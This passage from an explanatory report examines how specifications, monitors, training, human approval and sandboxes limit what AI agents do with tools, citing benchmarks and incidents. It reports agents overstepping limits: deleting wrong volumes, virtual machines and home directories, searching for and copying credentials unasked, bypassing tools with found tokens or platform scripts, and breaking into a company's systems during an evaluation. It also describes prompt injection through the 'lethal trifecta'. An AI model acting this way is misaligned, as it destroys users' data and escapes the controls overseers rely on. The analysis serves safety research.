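Neither method seems to have been applied to agents' tool calls yet. Khan describes both as the proper way to prove an assumption his work makes about locks, but leaves the proof to future work. AI agents write proofs in separation logic for the operating system mentioned above, but those proofs are about the operating system's code. Xiao and colleagues' contracts come closest to rely-guarantee reasoning, with assumptions in place of rely conditions, but they are used to supervise each agent separately. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes such contracts as standard for concurrent systems and their use with language-model agents as an open challenge. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent may assume that all the others keep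 their obligations, much as in the table, but those agents learn by trial and error in a modelled environment and don't call tools.

Parts of the two ideas do appear under other names. Sterling lets each agent see only a declared slice of the shared state, which is a form of separation without the logic. The 300-euro limit on relatives' spending in the last section works as a rely condition. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* lets an agent keep direct access to a shared record if the tool models cover everything the agent could do there and none of those actions break the required properties.

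A monitor could enforce an agent's guarantee at each call, so developers wouldn't need to know in advance which calls the model will choose. They would only have to check once that the guarantees and rely conditions are compatible. Something else would have to limit what people and older programs do when they use the same account without a monitor.

### Four limits

Trofimov and Novikov identify four points at which a runtime can't give a general guarantee without help from the tool or something else outside the agent. They present these limits as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work.

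One limit is that the runtime may not know whether an action took effect. Suppose a payment service offers no way to look up a payment or repeat a request safely, and its reply gets lost. If the runtime pays again, the customer may pay twice. If it commits the workflow, the payment may be missing. If it aborts and requests a refund, it may cancel a payment that never happened, and if it aborts without a refund, it may leave a completed payment in place. The runtime can avoid all four errors by waiting, but then the workflow may never end. Older work on distributed systems strongly supports this limit, having established that a sender on an unreliable connection can't be sure within a fixed time whether its message took effect.

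Irreversible effects can also clash with each other. If two agents send a customer emails with different delivery dates, no later action can make it as if the emails had been sent in a sensible order. A correction may help that customer, but no general method works for every such clash. The calls have to be put in order before they run, as CoAgent does when it holds irreversible calls back.

Compensation also can't undo what people have already done in response to an agent's action. If a supplier buys materials because of an order, withdrawing the order doesn't return the materials. The runtime can hold an order back until the order is certain, but it can't do the same with an offer in a negotiation, because the agent has to make the offer to find out how the other side will respond. The best protection then may be an offer that the agent can withdraw at a known cost.

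Finally, a runtime alone can't guarantee that several irreversible effects on different tools will either all happen or not happen at all. Suppose the flight and a cheaper hotel are both non-refundable, and the runtime holds both back until it has confirmed that the total is within budget. It then buys the flight, but the hotel's service fails. Atomix has the same limit. It retries a few times, then stops and records what succeeded and what failed. To do better, the runtime needs tools that can prepare an action and commit it later. If the hotel will hold a room for an hour, the agent can reserve the room first, buy the flight and then confirm the room. If the flight purchase fails, the hold expires and the customer loses nothing.

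## Why does a specified interface not fix what an agent does?

Suppose the customer with twenty storage volumes asks an agent to delete v, which holds old test data. The specification lets the agent delete one volume, provided it is in staging and no service uses it. Twelve of the twenty volumes meet these conditions. A monitor that enforces the rule perfectly protects the other eight, but the agent can still delete any one of the twelve, and eleven of those choices are wrong.

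The general argument goes like this:

1. An interface specification permits a set of traces.
2. For almost any task worth giving to an agent, that set contains more than one trace.
3. Which trace occurs depends on the model, its instructions and what it reads as it works.
4. Two agents behind the same interface can therefore do very different things.
5. Some permitted traces contain changes that nobody wants.

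Someone who knows only the interface can't predict what an agent will do, and a run that stayed within the interface's limits may still have done harm.

The argument assumes that something enforces the specification. If nothing does, or if the agent has another route to the resource, the set of possible traces is larger. The specification's author could avoid the problem by permitting exactly one trace, such as "list the volumes, delete v, stop", but would then have made every decision already, and an ordinary script would do the job. People use agents for tasks like repairing a faulty login because nobody knows the right steps in advance. Several studies from 2026 provide some evidence for the claims about what agents do with this freedom.

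### Eleven models with the same tools

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compared 11 models on the same interface. Each model got the same instructions, tools and 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The tools let an agent reply to the wrong customer or cancel a whole series of meetings when the user named only one.

For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised. If W(τ) is the set of changes an agent made in trace τ, and A is the authorised set plus a few bookkeeping entries, the changes beyond the task are:

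W(τ) \ A

A program works this out from the trace, without using a model as judge. For ambiguous requests, A is empty. For example, one user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The instructions told the models to ask in such cases, so any change made before asking counts as unauthorised.

Agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rates for six of the models were:

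| Model | Goal met | Runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes three times as often. Both models had the same interface, so it can't explain the difference. The contents of the accounts also seem to matter. The rate of unauthorised changes was 22.1% when the target was part of something larger, such as a recurring series or an email thread, and 9.4% when it stood alone, although the tasks in the two groups also differed in other ways.

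Ambiguous requests account for more than half of the runs with unauthorised changes. Agents made such changes in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks and 8.4% of runs on the rest. Ambiguous tasks also inflate the study's figure for runs that met the goal but included an unauthorised change, which is 12.8%. These tasks have no goal to check, so the program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. On the 156 clear tasks the figure is 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often an agent completes a task but also makes an unauthorised change.

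These rates measure lack of authorisation, not harm. An agent that replies to a customer and also comments on the linked internal ticket has gone beyond the task, but some users would be glad of the comment. The rate of unintended side effects is therefore probably below 15.2%. The figure falls to 7.6% if only changes visible outside the workspace count. Three people who hadn't built the benchmark reviewed a sample of the changes. In the 78 cases where a clear majority of them agreed, their verdict matched the program's 72 times.

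### Coding agents that tidy too much

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents with shell access. They call an action overeager if the prompt doesn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. In one scenario, a user asks for a general clean-up of a folder with five files, two of which are rubbish. Another, ".env.old", looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of the passwords for a production system. Three of the four products they tested deleted it.

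Qu and colleagues ran 500 such scenarios. Three of the models ran inside all four products, which gives a grid of overeager rates:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet has the highest rate of the three models in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI, so ranking the models requires knowing which product they will run in. Differences along a row come from the model, but differences down a column are harder to interpret because the products have different tools and built-in instructions, and OpenHands stops to ask whether it should continue.

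To isolate the effect of instructions, the researchers ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a paragraph stating what the user consented to, keeping the files and tools identical. Without the paragraph, the share of runs flagged as overeager rose from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax and from zero to 17.1% for GLM. The direction of this effect is better established than its size. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, the difference for GLM shrank to 2.6 points, and when they repeated the MiniMax runs without the paragraph, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. A manual check of 50 runs found that about a quarter of those flagged as overeager were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

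### Rates in ordinary work

Both benchmarks contain traps, so neither shows how often agents overstep in everyday use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a document on the model's capabilities and safety tests, comes closer. It describes a test in which recorded coding sessions by OpenAI staff were stopped partway, and Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, each continued from the same point. Another model simulated the tools' replies, and a monitor graded each continuation for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system.

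Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, gives the rates as 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If those figures are right, a company whose agents produced 10,000 comparable responses a day would see about two level 3 actions a day with Sol and one every three days or so with GPT-5.5.

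One of OpenAI's examples from internal use closely resembles the volume deletion above. A user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). Sol couldn't find them under the names it had, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed their working files. It later acknowledged that someone's uncommitted work on one of them might be gone.

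OpenAI has since reported that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in tests of browsing and office work. A company that moved from GPT-5.5 to Sol and then to Astra, without changing its tools, may have seen its risk go up and then down. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and the two sets of results are on different scales.

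### The same model with a different interface

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, ran the opposite experiment, in which the model stayed the same and the interface changed. His starting point is the lost reply from the previous section, where the agent gets only a timeout and can't tell whether a payment went through. Write Γ(h) for what the agent can observe through the interface after history h, and Safe(h) for the next steps that are safe after h. Wang calls the situation ambiguous if:

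Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and Safe(h) ∩ Safe(h′) = ∅

When two histories look identical to the agent and no single next step is safe after both, a better model may guess correctly more often, but no model can be right every time. The interface can solve this by providing a lookup that distinguishes the two histories, or by using an identifier that marks repeats so that one step is safe after both.

In each comparison, Wang kept the task, the service behind the tools, the starting state, the injected fault and the model fixed, and changed only the interface. He used three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) on six kinds of task. Two of his seven main comparisons concern how agents find the right tool in a large catalogue. The other five were:

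| Fault | What the stronger interface offers | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The connection breaks | A way to resume the same call | Recovery up 100 |
| The running program loses its memory of the call | A stored record of the call | Recovery up 100 |
| The reply gets lost after the effect has happened | Protection against repeating the effect | Duplicated effects down 56.9 |
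| The data or the permission changes after the agent has looked | A check at the moment of writing | Unsafe changes down 50.0 |
| The tool reports the wrong outcome | A way to check the real outcome | Wrong final claims down 27.8 |

The interface has a large effect on what happens. The two gains of 100 points follow almost directly from the design, since an agent can't resume a call if the interface gives it no way to do so. Both gains were the same for all three models.

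The last row better shows the limits of an interface. A way to check outcomes reduced wrong final claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang's traces show that Sol received the evidence and could use it, but already reported outcomes cautiously enough to avoid the errors. With the weaker interface, two models therefore made false claims that the third did not, even though all three had the same tools and faults. Preventing duplicates also helped Sol less, presumably because it repeated fewer calls blindly.

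Wang chose faults that each feature was meant to handle and ran most of the tests on simulated services, so his figures don't show how often such faults occur. When he repeated the safety tests on a real database, the weaker interfaces led to nine duplicated effects and three unsafe changes, and the stronger ones led to none.

### Harmless calls that combine into harm

An agent can search a user's email, read a web page and send a message outside the company. Each call may be within its limits, but together they give the agent what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. As Model Context Protocol explains, a language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions placed in a page or a calendar event, so the page may lead the agent to send out the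 private emails. If an attacker planned this, it is deliberate misuse, but an agent could cause the same leak by accident, for example by pasting an email thread into a supplier's contact form to explain what the user needs.

Agents also tend to collect more private data than they need. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, and compared the tools each model called with the smallest set that would answer the request. For example, an agent can look up a bank balance with one call, but it may also fetch the transaction history and card details. The models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. The ratio was close to 1 for precise requests and about 2.7 for vague ones, though a person who asks a vague question may well want a fuller answer. Reading the extra data is not itself a side effect, because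 it changes nothing, but the agent can later include anything it has read in a message.

No label on a single tool can rule out a harmful combination of tools, and there are too many combinations to review. The largest server in one of the studies below has 83 tools, which make 91,881 possible groups of three. The best counterargument is that a monitor can make this review unnecessary by applying one rule to the whole session. Each tool would carry three labels (249 in total for this server), showing whether it reads private data, takes in untrusted content, or sends anything out. The monitor would then block outgoing messages once the session had both read private data and taken in untrusted content.

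This reply works for combinations that someone has already identified. It would not stop an agent from detaching a volume from its service in order to delete it, which needs its own rule. It also blocks legitimate work, as the tests of typed agents showed.

### Tools that can do almost anything

As noted earlier, the only reliable limit on what an agent can do through a shell is what its account may touch. Soon after GPT-5.6 came out, it deleted the home directories of what OpenAI called "a handful" of users. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model was trying to overwrite $HOME, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's personal files, but deleted the files instead. OpenAI called this an "honest mistake". The deletions happened in a mode that gives the model full access with no sandbox, so the interface permitted every step.

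Agents complete far fewer tasks when narrow tools replace the shell. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 32.9% of them with a catalogue of narrow tools, 72.7% with a terminal, and 73.5% with a single tool that could send any request to the platform's API. Part of the gap arose because the catalogues lacked necessary operations, as was the case for 210 of the 330 tasks on ServiceNow, a platform for managing office services. But even on tasks that the tools could in principle handle, the narrow catalogue reached only 51.6%, against 72.7% for the terminal, often because a tool didn't expose a field that the task required.

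The narrow catalogue didn't fully confine the agent either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent created a script on the platform and ran it there to reach data that no tool exposed. A catalogue that lets an agent do this contains a general-purpose tool, so it limits the agent only to what such a script can reach.

The researchers respond by proposing limits on the account instead of the commands. An agent that only has to look things up can use a read-only account, with the restrictions on credentials and network access described earlier for monitors. The shell can still reach "everything the account may touch", but that is now very little. This seems right, although the researchers did not test the arrangement, and in their own set-up the agent could read the credentials. Vaughan reports that none of the known GPT-5.6 deletions happened under Codex CLI's sandbox or approval settings. That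 fits the argument, but it is weak evidence without a count of how many people used each setting.

An account limit is also coarse. A coding agent must be able to change the project it works on, so a shell confined to the project folder can still destroy everything in it.

### Other routes to the same resource

The PocketOS agent bypassed the tools meant for it by using a token it found in a file. OpenAI's system card describes a milder case. A user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running on a remote machine, but the job couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders on the local machine for stored credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. OpenAI notes that the user had not authorised it to find and move credentials. In August 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR reported that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation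 had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before. Even a company that develops AI models therefore can't assume that a boundary will hold.

Isolation is arguably a property of the environment, so engineers can look for stray credentials and open network routes without knowing anything about the model. A route they close stays closed for every agent, but an agent can still get around the isolation through any route they miss.

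Past experience is also a poor test of whether a boundary works, because an agent that never looks for a way around it won't reveal that one exists. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence partly explains its higher rate of serious actions. A boundary that gave no trouble for a year with a less persistent model may have held only because that model never seriously tried to get past it.

### People who react

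When a user asks for a meeting to start at 11, the calendar tool changes one field of one event. If the agent also sends an unrequested invitation to all the partners at another company who are on the event, they may move their own appointments to fit. No specification of the calendar covers how the partners respond. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 169 of the 337 runs with unauthorised changes included a change that people outside the workspace could see.

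As the previous section explained, a later correction can't reliably reverse what people have done in the meantime. But a specification can control who learns of a change and when. The calendar tool could update the event silently and hold the invitations until the user approves them, which would prevent the harm here and require asking the user one question. This works less well when the agent's task is to communicate, such as answering customers' complaints.

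### Limits that hold for every agent

None of this defeats the strongest argument for specifications, which is that a limit that holds for every possible agent doesn't depend on predicting what any agent will do. If every permitted trace keeps some protection intact, it makes no difference to that protection which trace occurs:

if Permitted ⊆ Safe, then τ ∈ Safe for every trace τ that any agent can produce

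The theorem about the travel contract has this form, and the same holds for the twenty volumes. If the rule works, the eight volumes outside it are as safe with a careless model as with a careful one, and they stay safe when the customer changes models. Measured rates don't give this assurance, because a rate measured for one model and one set of instructions may not apply to another.

What the limit can't do is choose among the traces inside it. Write L(τ) for the loss that trace τ causes and P(τ) for the probability that the agent produces it. Then:

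expected loss = Σ P(τ) × L(τ) ≤ the largest L(τ) among permitted traces

The specification determines which traces appear in the sum, and therefore the worst case, but the agent largely determines how probable each trace is. Suppose that deleting the wrong staging volume costs at most 8,000 euros, the value of a month of somebody's work. Two agents can share this worst case and still differ in expected loss, which is at most 8 euros per task for an agent that picks the wrong volume once in 1,000 tasks and up to 400 euros for one that does so once in 20.

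The harms that remain depend on the limit. In each of these cases, assume that the limit holds without exception:

| Limit | What no agent can do | What an agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at most one volume, in staging and not in use | Delete production data | Delete the wrong staging volume |
| Spend at most 2,000 euros | Overspend | Spend it all on a trip for the wrong dates |
| Email only the people invited to a meeting | Write to strangers | Give them the wrong time, or embarrass a colleague |
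| Change files only in the project folder | Damage the rest of the machine | Delete the only copy of a file in the project |
| Require approval for each payment | Pay without approval | Miss a deadline by never asking |

In most of these cases, the agent chooses the wrong object, content or time, and the wrong action has the same form as the right one. In the last, the agent fails to act, which no ban on actions can prevent.

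The limit could be narrowed until it allows only the wanted changes. The authorised sets in *Task Success Is Not Enough* are limits of this kind, and a monitor that enforced them would have prevented every unauthorised change. But the researchers could write those sets because they had invented the tasks and knew the answers. In real use, somebody has to work out the authorised set from the user's request, and this is the step at which the agents went wrong. A separate program might do it better, or at least make different mistakes, but it would still face the incompleteness that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe. It could not determine which of the two emails from Alice to forward, because only the user knows that.

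## What do specifications add to training, human approval and isolation?

Other safeguards can help where a specification can't. A developer can train the model to ask the user which of Alice's two emails to forward. A sandbox can limit the damage from forwarding the wrong one without any information about the emails. But each of these safeguards also allows some failures that a specification would prevent, so the value of a specification depends partly on which other safeguards are in place.

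### Training an agent to leave things alone

Researchers treated side effects as a training problem years before language models began calling tools. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the example, later used by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, of a robot that might break a vase while carrying a box. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract reward for breaking it, but the room contains many other things the robot could damage, and a reward that covers only the box gives it no incentive to avoid damaging them. The paper notes that this resembles the frame problem.

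One of its suggestions is to penalise change itself, but the designer then has to choose what to measure the change against. If the designer penalises any difference from the starting state, the robot will also resist changes that people make. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing works better, but doing nothing can be harmful, for instance when the robot is already carrying a heavy box.

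Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned this idea into a method called attainable utility preservation. Besides its real task, the agent learns how well it could pursue several other goals, which the designer can generate at random. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total reward the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Write ∅ for doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward R then becomes:

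Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. In one of the paper's test worlds, a small grid, a crate stands between the agent and its goal. The direct route pushes the crate into a corner, where it stays for good, while a longer route leaves it movable. Here is how the penalty might work with three extra goals, invented values for them, and the paper's default λ of 0.67:

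| Action | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ | Penalty | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate sideways | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0.20 |

The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and this reward shrinks by 0.4% with each step. If wedging the crate saves two steps, the agent gains less than 0.01 and loses 0.20 by doing so, so it takes the longer route.

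The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so the rise in Q₂ adds to it. An agent that avoided being switched off would keep more of its options than one that did nothing, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. Relative reachability, a rival penalty from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), counts only losses in the agent's ability to reach other states. Attainable utility preservation gave the best outcome in all five test worlds, relative reachability in three, and an ordinary learning agent in two. But the version of attainable utility preservation that succeeded in all five had a perfect model of its world, and a version without one interfered with the off-switch.

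This method is now mostly of historical interest. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) points out that it requires the best achievable value for every extra goal and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. An agent can learn those values by trial and error on a small grid, but not when it has access to a company's email. Overman and Bayati's version for language models replaces the values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and uses the scores to choose among proposed actions instead of to train the agent.

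*RLVP* (2026) trains a language model with a reward for completing a task and a separate penalty for each harmful step on the way. The rules for its system administration and customer service tasks include checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that the system has just refused. Models trained only on outcomes completed the tasks but broke the rules, while those trained with the penalty completed about as many tasks with almost no violations. On a harder benchmark that a small model rarely solved, the penalty cut harmful actions roughly sixfold. The method needs a program that can recognise a violation, so somebody still has to write the rules. These rules serve as a specification that shapes the model instead of blocking its calls, and they don't protect against side effects that nobody anticipated.

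Teaching a model to ask seems harder. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained models learned to ask which contact the user meant when a name was ambiguous. The 11 models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* acted without asking, despite their instructions, in 10.6% of runs on ambiguous tasks when the items stood alone and in 76.1% when the items belonged to a thread or a recurring series.

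A penalty also leaves the agent able to take the harmful action when the gain exceeds the penalty. In the crate example, the agent would wedge the crate if doing so gained it more than 0.20. An enforced limit blocks the action whatever the gain, but only if someone has listed that action. Another advantage of training is that it affects everything the model does, including calls that bypass the monitor. A model that had learned to check before deleting might not have sent the request that destroyed PocketOS's database.

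### How often people approve

Many limits rely on the user to approve or refuse an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in the company's coding agent. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But the post also describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command during coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

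Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, which uses a classifier to review calls in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so adding their review would have raised the total only to 943. The company published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also working in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people might take more care with their own files.

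*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found lower approval rates among 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The group that decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. A second group, which decided only on the actions left after a model had let some of the routine ones through, approved 46% of the seven.

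A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group had the weakest protection, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. In this group, 148 of 245 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them with a participant's approval. The "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered.

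The approval rates aren't strictly comparable, since people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts. Some of the extra actions people approved were also welcome, or at least harmless. For example, the agent asked 31 people in the third group whether it could call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't require, and all of them agreed. The "never" rules worked so well partly because the researchers had matched actions to rules by hand. When a language model did the matching in a separate test, it let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

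These figures matter for any limit of the form "no deletion without approval". Even if a monitor always enforces that limit, the customer can still lose the production volume, because a person may approve the deletion without noticing what it would destroy. If users behaved like Anthropic's testers, they would approve about six out of seven dangerous commands.

Adding more prompts may make this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that a system that refers more actions to the reviewer can be less safe than one that refers fewer. This is a calculation, not an experiment on people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured. Users also start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines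 instead of trust. A system that learned its permissions from past approvals could therefore allow actions that the user never considered.

Specifications can settle most calls automatically, so users have fewer to approve. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks in a benchmark with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task, although the approvers were simulated. Specifications can also tell the user what a call will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, doesn't show which files the script will delete. A declared effect such as "delete v and its backups"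 gives the user something to judge, if it is accurate.

Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve each call. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely turned down for reasons other than safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read them. If a monitor held the agent to the approved plan, as Soteria's strict mode does, one careful decision would cover many calls.

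### The case for a box

In January 2026, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on agent safety, argued in *Agent Safety is a Box* that control over what an agent does has to sit outside the agent. People use agents because they find their own way to a goal, he reasoned, so restricting how the model thinks also makes it less useful. A fixed layer around the agent can limit what it does without restricting how the model thinks.

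His box consists of a runtime and a gateway. The runtime gives each session its own isolated environment and blocks all network traffic except to the gateway. The gateway controls which tools the agent gets and checks each call against a policy. If the policy allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price, refunds can't exceed sales, whatever instructions reach the model.

The sample policy in Brooker's post lets the agent issue any refund below 500 but doesn't count refunds, so ten refunds of 499 on the same order would all pass. To enforce one refund per order, the gateway or the refund tool would need a record of earlier refunds. Brooker's employer sells the runtime and gateway he describes, but his argument supports using isolation and specifications together, and it applies equally to anyone else's runtime and gateway.

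Without such a policy, isolation protects the machine but not a remote account that the agent is allowed to use. When an agent deletes a Railway volume, the deletion happens on Railway's computers, under the customer's authority. A sandbox that filters traffic by address, like the one in Adam and colleagues' prototype, must either allow all requests to Railway or block them all, which would prevent the agent from managing volumes. Stopping just the deletion requires either a read-only account or a gateway that reads each call.

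Brooker acknowledges in a footnote that the tools must not have unexpected side effects. He thinks cloud providers have already done much of this work, because they assume that clients may be hostile and restrict their access. These restrictions protect customers from one another, but they don't protect a customer from an agent that holds the customer's own token.

Isolation also takes upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that automatically approving everything inside a sandbox limits the damage only if the configuration is right. Even a well-configured sandbox contains things worth protecting. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than expected while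 staying inside their permitted workspace.

MCP's users disagree about how far to rely on isolation. According to Model Context Protocol, developers who build autonomous agents rely on sandboxes, treat confirmations as friction and barely notice tool annotations. Firms that adopt MCP want a richer set of annotations than the protocol offers. They probably differ because a sandbox can enclose the machine that holds a developer's project, but a firm's agents need access to the accounts that hold its customer records.

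No MCP client lets users filter tools by their annotations. The maintainers consider GitHub's read-only mode the nearest equivalent in production, and about 17% of users enable it. That figure is a poor measure of demand for finer limits, because people whose agents need to write to GitHub can't use the mode.

### Shared infrastructure

An operator can isolate its own agents, but other people who use the same resource also need to know who changed it and how to restore it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose systems and protocols that would be external to the agents and shared by many organisations. They compare training an agent to teaching someone to drive, and this infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts.

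For attribution, they propose linking each agent to a person or company that can answer for it, though the link need not be public. Certificates would carry claims about the agent that others can verify, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID would identify one running instance of the agent and hold its certificates.

IDs could make some specifications easier to enforce. For example, the earlier rule forbids an agent from deleting a volume it has detached. If the agent starts a helper that deletes the volume, the service may treat the two as unrelated callers and allow the deletion. An ID that links the helper to the agent would let the service apply the rule to both. Existing access tokens don't provide this link, and each works with only one service.

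A certificate is worth little if the issuer doesn't check the claims. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

They also propose rollbacks, which would let an authorised party void or undo an agent's action, as banks do with fraudulent payments. Unlike the compensation in a saga, a rollback need not be part of the agent's own workflow. For example, two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is void if an independent party finds that one agent manipulated the other. Railway's 48-hour window for restoring a volume is a limited form of rollback for a single operation.

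Some harms can't be rolled back, such as an injury caused by a robot. Merchants may resist rollbacks because they can't plan around orders that might be reversed. Rollbacks also create moral hazard, since users who expect someone else to reverse mistakes have less reason to watch their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest tying rollbacks to insurance, so that users bear some of the cost through premiums or deductibles. Rollbacks are easier to adopt than IDs because a single service can offer them on its own, while an ID helps only if other parties recognise it.

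### Four failures compared

The table compares these safeguards with an enforced specification on four failures from earlier sections. The first is choosing the wrong target, such as the wrong staging volume. *Task Success Is Not Enough* recorded unauthorised changes in 7.8% of runs on tasks with a tempting wrong target. The second is repeating a payment after a lost reply. Like the agent, a user who sees the second request may not know whether the first payment went through. The third is a harmful combination of permitted calls, such as reading private emails and then posting text outside the company. The last is a tool that does something its description leaves out. The model and the user may both rely on that description, but a sandbox doesn't.

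| | Wrong target | Duplicated action | Harmful combination | False tool description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** (needs examples or rules for good behaviour) | Can make it rarer | Can teach the model to check first, if the tool allows it | Can discourage known patterns | Misses it if the model trusts the description |
| **Human approval** (needs a person who understands the effect) | Catches it if the prompt names the target and the person reads it | Often misses it | Misses it if each prompt shows one call | Misses it if the prompt repeats the description |
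| **Isolation** (needs a boundary) | Misses it if both targets are inside | Misses it if the payment service is reachable | Stops it if the boundary removes a necessary step | Contains local effects but not remote ones |
| **Shared infrastructure** (needs to know who acted and how to reverse it) | May restore what the agent changed | May refund the second payment | Can trace the calls, but can't undo a leak | May reverse some effects |
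| **Enforced specification** (needs the forbidden effects and a true account of the tool) | Stops only targets outside the limit | Stops it if the service recognises repeats | Stops combinations that a rule covers | Misses it unless someone checks the tool |
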